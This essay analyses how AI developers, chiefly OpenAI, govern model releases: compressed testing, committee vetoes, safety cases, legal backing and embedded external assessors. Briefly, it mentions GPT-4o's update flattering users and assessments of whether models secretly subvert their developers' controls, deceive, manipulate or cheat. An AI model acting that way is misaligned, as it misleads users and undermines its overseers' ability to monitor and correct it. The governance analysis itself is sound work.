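In April 2025, press reports said that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, answered that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A similar dispute arose over GPT-4o in 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety, while another representative acknowledged that the company had compressed the review.

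OpenAI had a good reason to want faster tests. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A six-month test would be of little use if OpenAI replaced the model after three months. A company can also run automated tests overnight, on every version, with exactly the same questions each time.

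But automation shortens only part of the work. Computers can run ten thousand known questions in an afternoon, while outside experts may need weeks to learn how a new model behaves before they know what to ask. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users passed its automated tests because none of them measured flattery. OpenAI says it still uses expert-led studies to check that the automated tests measure the right things. That is the right division of labour, but those studies are the part a company is most likely to cut when the deadline is short.

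Engineers also need time to fix whatever the tests find. If results arrive on Thursday and the launch is on Friday, the company must either launch with the problem or cancel an announced launch. It can make time for fixes by testing an earlier version while training continues, but it then has to repeat the most important tests on the final model, since later training may have changed the results. A good way to judge whether fast evaluation is still useful is to track how often it changes the model or its launch date.

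### What silence means

Product teams reasonably want reviewers to have a deadline, because otherwise a busy committee can stop a product by never reviewing it. A deadline helps only if everyone knows what happens when the reviewers miss it.

| If the deadline passes | Likely abuse | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| The launch goes ahead | The team submits 300 pages in the committee's busiest week | Small changes that the company can quickly undo |
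| The launch waits | Reviewers block a product without giving a reason | Releases that are dangerous or hard to undo |
| A more senior person decides | Either side lets the deadline pass to get a friendlier judge | Urgent cases and disputes |

If the committee's silence counts as approval, an overworked committee approves more launches than a well-staffed one, and management can weaken the review by not hiring anyone. If silence counts as refusal, a staff shortage delays launches, so the product teams will ask for more reviewers. This is a strong practical reason to make refusal the default for anything serious.

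Holding every unreviewed launch by default would be too expensive. If a defect costs $200m and a month's delay costs $4m, as in the earlier example, it is cheaper for the company to let a launch through unreviewed than to hold it for a month and then review it, provided that fewer than about 3.7% of such launches are defective. Most small updates are probably well below that rate, though the comparison assumes that the harm falls mainly on the company.

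The US Food and Drug Administration treats its own silence as approval for drug trials but not for drug sales. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the agency receives its application, provided the agency has not objected and an ethics board has approved the trial. It may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. A trial exposes a limited number of patients under supervision, and the agency can halt it at any time, so a mistaken approval by silence does less damage in a trial than it would on the market.

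OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 for training frontier models set a time limit for responding to high-priority safety alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the training run pauses automatically, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. This is better than relying on tired staff to decide to stop. However, an engineer could acknowledge an alert with a click to keep the run going and investigate later. A stricter rule would resume the countdown after the acknowledgement until somebody recorded a reason for continuing.

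The SAG's silence about a release has no such effect, since OpenAI's leadership can launch without waiting for the group.

A deadline also needs a fair starting point. If the clock starts when the team sends its first document, the team can hold back the test results until the last day. If it starts only when the reviewers say they have everything, they can keep delaying it by asking for more documents. The company could publish a fixed list of required evidence, start the clock when the team has submitted everything on it, and let the reviewers pause the clock once.

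### Approval in stages

A committee that is unsure about a model can approve a small step and wait for the results. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold while it trained and tested smaller models to gather evidence about their behaviour. This delayed the run but not the rest of the research programme, though a larger model may behave differently from the smaller ones.

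OpenAI's scheme, published in November, works similarly, with one safety review before employees use a model in their daily work and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 describes what the company examines at each step. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Before public release, it runs more safety tests, re-examines alerts from staff use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. If the evidence falls short, the company says it will stop training or hold back the release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

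Reviewing in stages saves time because the reviewers do not have to settle every question at the beginning. Staff use also produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot, since employees give the model thousands of ordinary tasks that nobody designed as tests. The disadvantage is that refusing becomes much harder as the stages progress. By the last review, hundreds of employees may rely on the model and the marketing department may have set a release date. The reviewers can protect themselves from this pressure by writing down the requirements for the next stage before the current one begins.

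Conditions attached to an approval can also be too vague to enforce. No team could be shown to have broken a condition like "Monitor use closely." A better condition is "Restrict access again if more than five accounts a week get past the filters," because the reviewers can check it and an engineer can program the restriction in advance, so nobody has to argue for it. If a condition depends on work after the launch, such as a missing test that the team promises to finish within a month, the approval should expire when the month ends. Otherwise the team will move on to the next product, and the reviewers will have no way to make it finish the work.

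### Who judges the safety case?

OpenAI now wants a safety case before a large run of reinforcement learning starts or continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The method can save time because the developer chooses the argument and evidence instead of working through a long checklist, much of which may not apply to the model.

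The developer's freedom is also a problem, because the people who want to train the model write the argument for training it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommended processes for reviewing safety cases as well as producing them. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines contain three such checks.

First, another employee writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to reply. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Finally, internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the document, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

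The dissent report is probably the most useful of these for the time it takes. In September, OpenAI's safety case had wrongly assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet. Someone whose job was to challenge the document might have asked who had tested that assumption. But the writer needs time, technical access and a career that does not depend on the training team. If the same colleague writes a mild report for every run, the reports add little but paperwork.

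The senior reviewers are company executives, and at least one of them is responsible for the research that the training run is meant to advance. On paper, however, several people can now stop a run, while the chief executive alone decides on a release unless the board committee intervenes. Giving each reviewer a separate veto is also cautious, because the most worried reviewer decides. It works less well if the reviewers settle on a common view beforehand.

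OpenAI also intends to hold the leader of each run responsible for the safety case and to count this in performance reviews. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company has to begin its plan for pausing every affected run. This makes a quick approval safer because it depends on facts that staff can keep checking.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. It was still introducing the guidelines when it published them. For now, a reviewer may therefore receive a document that is structured like a safety case but has much weaker evidence, and would need to be willing to reject it for that reason.

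### When judgement overrides a score

All these methods rely on a standard that stays fixed during the review. OpenAI's standards can change because, in both of its frameworks, the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Test scores inform that judgment but don't determine it.

There is a good case for letting reviewers use judgement, because tests of dangerous capabilities are new and some turn out to be faulty. A model might score highly because it had seen the answers in training, or poorly because a tool crashed. A company that followed the score blindly would be wrong in both cases. Judgement can also make a company more careful. In August 2026, OpenAI applied stricter requirements to Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical for cybersecurity. It did not conclude that the model was Critical until 1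 September, after more tests, so under a rule that required proof, the stricter requirements would have come later.

Written rules go out of date quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI came to consider its framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, said the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

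But the same clause lets a company explain away a score it dislikes. Almost every test has some flaw, and people look harder for flaws in a result that would delay a launch than in one that would allow it. If OpenAI decided that a model was below a threshold despite a high score, outsiders could not easily tell whether the judgement was sound or merely convenient.

The clause would be much safer if it made lowering a model's rating harder than raising it. The SAG could raise a rating on suspicion alone, as OpenAI did with Astra. To rate a model lower than its scores indicate, the company would need to name the flaw in the test, repeat the test without the flaw if possible, and publish both results. The SAG would keep the flexibility it needs under uncertainty, and only the decisions that someone might be tempted to get wrong would require extra work.

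### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes this provision as a sign of growing competitive pressure to release models quickly.

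The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve less once an equally capable model is available without them. A criminal whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, while a hospital's security team still has to work under OpenAI's restrictions. The restrictions may even increase total risk if they drive customers to the less careful company.

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

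The last of these conditions is weaker than it sounds, because the rival's safeguards set the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could go down to 61% and still be more protective, although the share of attempts that succeed would rise from 5% to 39%. Preventing a large reduction therefore depends on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. If several companies each weakened their safeguards after concluding that their own change made no meaningful difference to overall risk, the combined increase could still be large.

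The company may not need the clause. When the SAG assesses the safeguards for an ordinary release, it already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A rival's careless launch could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without a formal adjustment, and the duty to tell the public would then not apply.

| Limit | What the clause requires | What would make it firmer |
|---|---|---|
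| Notice | No period before the lower standard applies | 30 days, with no waiting period for stricter standards |
| Publication | Public acknowledgement and some supporting information | The old and new safeguards, the evidence about the rival, and any objection from the SAG |
| Board approval | None | Consent of the Safety and Security Committee |
| End date | None | Expiry after six months, or when the rival improves its safeguards |

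Advance notice of rule changes matters most, because a company has the strongest reason to lower its standard just before a launch. A 30-day wait before a change takes effect would remove most of the advantage of changing the rule for one product. It would rarely make anyone less safe, since a company hardly ever needs weaker safeguards urgently except for commercial reasons. OpenAI's newer framework doesn't provide this notice, because it lets the company publish a material change up to 30 days after making it.

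Publication alone would not stop a determined company, but it would let rivals and regulators dispute the facts. A competitor that OpenAI accused of having poor safeguards would very likely reply. Board approval is useful because it takes the final decision away from the executive who has to answer for lost sales.

A common standard would reduce the need for such a clause. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before taking their models past agreed limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and what evidence would be enough to pass it. Until developers agree on both, each company will decide for itself whether a rival's behaviour justifies lowering its own standard.

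## What makes a committee's veto hold against its own company?

A company that can lower its safety standard can usually also weaken or abolish the committee that applies it. Most large American developers are Delaware corporations, whose directors can normally dissolve a committee they created by resolution, or change its members, by passing another resolution. Such a committee keeps its veto only while most directors want it to, and they are most likely to change their minds when it blocks something valuable.

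A veto is harder to remove if someone outside the boardroom has to agree.

| Where the veto is written | Who can remove it |
|---|---|
| Company policy | Usually the chief executive |
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors |
| Bylaws | The shareholders, and often the directors on their own |
| Certificate of incorporation | The directors and shareholders together, with the consent of any class of shares that has its own say |
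| Contract with a separate organisation | The company, if that organisation agrees |
| Agreement with a state attorney general | The company, if the attorney general agrees |
| Statute | The legislature |

A veto near the bottom of the table is harder to repeal but not always easier to enforce. A company can break a contract and pay damages, and a state can fail to enforce its own statute. A chief executive can also leave the veto in place but avoid sending contentious launches to the committee.

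### When an ethics board's decisions can bind

Schuett and colleagues argue that a company can make an ethics board's decisions legally binding if the board is a separate organisation and both sides agree to this in a contract. If the board is part of the company, they consider making its decisions binding "very difficult, if not impossible". A company can't sign a contract with itself, and a committee of employees, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), can't sue the chief executive for ignoring it. Directors are in a better position because they can dismiss the chief executive.

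Schuett and colleagues point out that even with a contract, an outside board cannot force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract. If launching now instead of in three months were worth $60m to a company, and the contract set a $20m penalty for ignoring the board, the company could launch, pay the penalty and still be $40m better off.

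A higher penalty might not solve this, because American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed penalty far above the other side's expected loss. An ethics board loses almost nothing when a company ignores it, because the people at risk are outsiders who never signed the contract. A court could in principle order the company to comply instead, but a company that agreed to this in advance would give up a great deal of control. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a powerful external board.

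A contract can also allow an override without making it easy. Schuett and colleagues mention the option of letting the company's directors overrule the ethics board only by at least as large a majority as the ethics board reached. If the ethics board opposed a launch by nine votes to two, or 82%, six of seven directors would have to vote for the launch. If the vote was six to five, four directors would be enough. The company would have much less flexibility when the reviewers were nearly unanimous than when they were closely divided.

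A veto is of little use if the company can replace the people who hold it. Schuett and colleagues recommend letting a company remove members only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as misconduct, and never because of what they decided. An ethics board is also more independent if it chooses its own new members. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has neither protection.

### Resignation and publicity

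Most advisory boards have no binding contract. In 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of Taser-equipped drones. A few weeks later, chief executive Rick Smith announced a plan for drones in schools, days after a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine of the board's members resigned over the plan, and Axon paused the project.

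The resignations worked after the vote had failed, but they also ended the board. Later that year, Axon announced a new council. According to Schuett and colleagues, it gives feedback on a limited number of products. Members can carry out a threat to resign only once, and the company may replace them with people who are less likely to object.

Resignation works best when outsiders can understand the dispute. Armed drones in schools made a simple news story, but few people would be as alarmed to learn that a company had tested a model for two weeks instead of four. The members of Axon's board also had little to lose financially, because Axon paid them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. An AI developer's employee may have to give up a large salary and valuable shares, and a confidentiality agreement may limit what they can say afterwards.

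Public pressure can destroy a review body as well as strengthen it. In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member external advisory council on AI, which planned to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned against one member's appointment, and the economist Alessandro Acquisti publicly declined to serve. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that, in many cases, a separate committee with enough time and expertise should choose a new board's first members.

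### Binding rulings on single posts

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether a particular post stays on Facebook or Instagram. Meta has agreed to carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions.

Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. The board has a budget of about $20m a year. Meta pays the trust several years in advance, so it can't easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next payment. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. A special committee of the board selects new members, though Meta appoints the trustees.

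Meta could accept binding decisions partly because a single post is worth almost nothing to it. A ruling may even help the company by making a controversial decision for it. A veto over a flagship AI model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company has much more reason to refuse it or break the agreement.

The board's recommendations on Meta's general policies are only advisory. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". It could still overrule Meta on any post that came before it, but the company had changed the rules for millions of other posts. An AI developer could similarly obey every decision of its release committee while raising the threshold at which a model needs the committee's review.

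### The removal and return of Sam Altman

A body can have strong legal powers and still be unable to use them. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The nonprofit controlled the business, and Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board despite having committed about $13bn. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

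Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Many employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86bn. The directors had the right to keep Altman out, but they would have been left with hardly any staff. An outside law firm later concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal.

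In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI's board had formal authority without real authority. Aghion and Tirole attribute this gap to who has the better information, but here it came from the employees' ability to leave together and take the value of the business with them.

These events are only partial evidence about a veto over releases. Delaying a model by a month is much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive. Far fewer people would resign over it, and the committee wouldn't have to find a new chief executive over a weekend. The directors had given no detailed public explanation, so employees could not judge whether the decision was justified. A committee that can point to a failed test is in a stronger position.

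Staff can also use their power to support a veto. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other leading companies who openly challenge executives and clash with company strategy. The companies need these researchers to build better models. The chief executive would find it hard to override a committee's objection if they supported it, but the committee might find it hard to keep objecting if they were impatient to launch.

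### What the attorneys general added

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. One is the power of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt a release, and others make this power harder to take away.

The memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the company's certificate of incorporation to include a rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law lets a certificate alter the directors' usual powers and duties, and the directors cannot amend a certificate by resolution. The certificate also restricts changes that would disproportionately harm the rights of the nonprofit's special class of shares.

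According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. The nonprofit could therefore replace the board if the company defied the SSC. The Delaware Department of Justice must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes. Notice is weaker than a right of consent, but it gives the attorney general time to object.

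These protections depend on the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI met the condition that at least two of them stay off the company's board when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, Christiano and the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, are the only two of the 11 directors without a seat on the company's board. The other nine could outvote them if the nonprofit had to decide whether to discipline the company.

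Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony that the SSC has used its authority at least twice is some evidence against this, but that evidence would be stronger if the public knew what the committee had stopped and whether management had objected.

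The attorneys general can enforce the agreements even if no director wants to. Not For Private Gain quotes California's Rob Bonta as promising to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings as being "not shy to go into the courtroom". They would probably notice if OpenAI abolished the SSC, but it would be much harder for them to notice if the committee still met but never objected. If the company launched a model against the committee's wishes, a lawsuit might begin only after millions of people had used it.

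### Anthropic's trust after the share listing

In 2023, Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed this power to grow until it covered a majority of the board. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the board must also consult the Trust before approving changes to the framework.

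The Trust has no veto over releases. If the trustees thought a launch was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace enough of them to change the decision. This arrangement suits slow problems, such as a board gradually losing interest in safety, but would be of little use just before a launch.

The arrangement Anthropic described in 2023 also included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible precaution against foolish trustees, but it means a committee that relies on the Trust's support ultimately relies on investors.

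Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the base offering was 980 million shares and that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. At that day's closing price, the new investors' shares were about 5% of the company. If the 2023 arrangement survived the listing and votes roughly follow shares, the people who could assemble a supermajority are still mostly founders, staff and earlier investors. As they sell, there will be more shareholders and they will be harder to organise, which protects the Trust, but more of them will be funds that bought the shares for the return.

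A listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over this balance if together they own 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2m when that is less than 2%. At a value of $1.75 trillion, 2% is $35bn, so the $2m threshold means many more investors can now bring a case.

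An investor could use this right to complain that delaying a launch had cost too much, or that the company had neglected its mission by launching too soon. Either complaint would be hard to win, because the law protects informed and disinterested directors unless nobody of sound judgement would have approved their decision. A director who delays a model and records the reason in writing should therefore have a good defence, though some directors may still prefer to avoid the lawsuit.

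### Can a company be fined for breaking its own framework?

In California, state law can back a committee's veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they review risks when deciding whether to deploy a model, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework. If a developer fails to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation.

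SB 53 doesn't require a review committee, but a developer could state in its framework that a model may not be released without a committee's approval. Launching without that approval would then break the law, which would give the committee legal backing it could hardly get from a contract. The developer could later delete this commitment, but would have to publish the change and explain it.

The same rule gives a company a reason to leave the sentence out, because a vaguer framework is harder to break. OpenAI's framework for regulators, for example, leaves the details of who approves a release to another document.

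The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tested the law in February 2026 by accusing OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law requires little more than to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. OpenAI failed to meet its own standard if Johnston's interpretation of the framework is right, but if the wording was ambiguous, the case shows how much ambiguous rules can protect the company that wrote them.

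The small fine is another weakness. In the earlier invented example, delaying a launch by one month costs a company $4m, four times the maximum penalty for one violation. However, a company might fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500m in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and will face penalties of up to $1m for a first violation. The maximum for repeat violations is $3m. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could sue over missing reports and false statements. A developer that publicly claimed to follow a framework it had broken would risk such a lawsuit.

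Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could discover that managers had bypassed a committee even if no employee complained. But a yearly audit might cover a launch from 11 months earlier, and the company could be selling several newer models by then.

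The European Union has much heavier penalties. Signing its code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to carry out their safety frameworks and assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not for breaching their frameworks alone, but a signatory that ignored its framework would struggle to prove that it had complied in some other way. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of $40bn could be fined up to $1.2bn.

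The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. This power may help an internal committee more than a fine would, because reviewers could warn the chief executive that a careless launch might end in an expensive withdrawal.

### The White House accord

The American government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that these controls work, and hire an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should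 receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The arrangement resembles the auditors' three lines model, with an outside auditor added. It gives the board committee a useful source of information that does not pass through the chief executive, but it is less clear about whether the committee can delay a launch. The committee could argue that it can't ensure a problem is fixed without that power, while the company could reply that the committee only has to follow up on the repairs.

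The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports several that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

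The promise about the board is weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor hired on 31 December would have had one month to examine the company by then, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. At its first meeting, the committee may therefore have little to rely on except management's account.

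Directors can be independent, in the sense of having no job at the company or business ties to it, and still owe their seats to its chief executive. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace the members of any committee of its board.

The accord has no penalties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission matters because the FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, and making a public safety promise while secretly ignoring it might count as deception.

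A voluntary deadline can still be useful. Journalists can ask each company on 1 January whom it hired, and having no answer would be embarrassing. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text leaves open whether the measures could become law. A company that had already appointed an auditor and a committee would have less reason to oppose a law that made its rivals do the same.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

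OpenAI has already let outsiders examine some of its work. In September 2026, after Anthropic announced a similar plan, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

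| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |
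| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four can stop a release. Their influence depends on what they can see, what they can publish and who has to listen. Apollo Research itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

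Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce's staff get privileged access to a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, the records of many earlier tests, and documents from safety cases. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and may reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

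Transluce accepts no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. This removes the financial incentive that worries critics of for-profit research ethics boards. An unpaid assessor may still want to be invited back, and Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz describes Goodfire's work as closer to a contractor's and cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, but Goodfire turned it down.

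The assessors also face limits on talking to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but under these rules an employee can't warn an assessor without management's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems with one another.

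### What the assessors can publish

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and can disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

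Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI delay or refuse to confirm an accurate statement. Apollo may report a refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know whether the missing information was serious.

The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that only employees use. The public therefore wouldn't hear from Transluce about a serious problem in an unreleased model while the launch decision was still open. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI, in its principles for assessors, also asks for time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit,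 but less so for a finding that a committee had reviewed a model badly.

The SSC will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, which could be more useful to the committee than the public report. Since the SSC has no known staff of its own, an outside report that management cannot edit would give its members independent evidence, as long as it arrived before the launch.

The SSC also has a role when Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions. Transluce goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the SSC. If that is not enough, it can approach the committee directly. Such a dispute would show whether the SSC is willing to overrule management on a question smaller than a launch.

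### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

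Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's description a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI intended to give (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen added that the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo's position on access. It promised selected models and training checkpoints, along with monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour. Apollo was to assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their controls, whether tests could provoke this, whether it had happened during employees' use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Access to part of one model's training might help with the first question but could hardly answer the others. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly called the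 access "insufficient to assess the claims" in Apollo's assignment.

But the word "selected" left OpenAI a lot of discretion, and Chen was talking about initial access, which could grow. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI narrowed the terms or Apollo had expected more than it had secured. A list of the models, records and staff that an assessor would see, agreed before the work began, would have made the disagreement much easier to settle.

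Apollo could accept less access, leave, or complain in public, and Meinke complained. Chen's objection to outside pressure is understandable in an ongoing negotiation, but publicity is one of the few forms of pressure available to an assessor without an enforceable contract. Publicity may be particularly effective here because, as Faisal reports, OpenAI has argued that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting outside organisations and that the government lacks the expertise to examine frontier models. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make if Apollo left.

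In the remarks Faisal quotes, neither Meinke nor Chen mentions taking the dispute to the SSC. The committee could intervene at little commercial cost, since giving six researchers access to more records would not delay a product.
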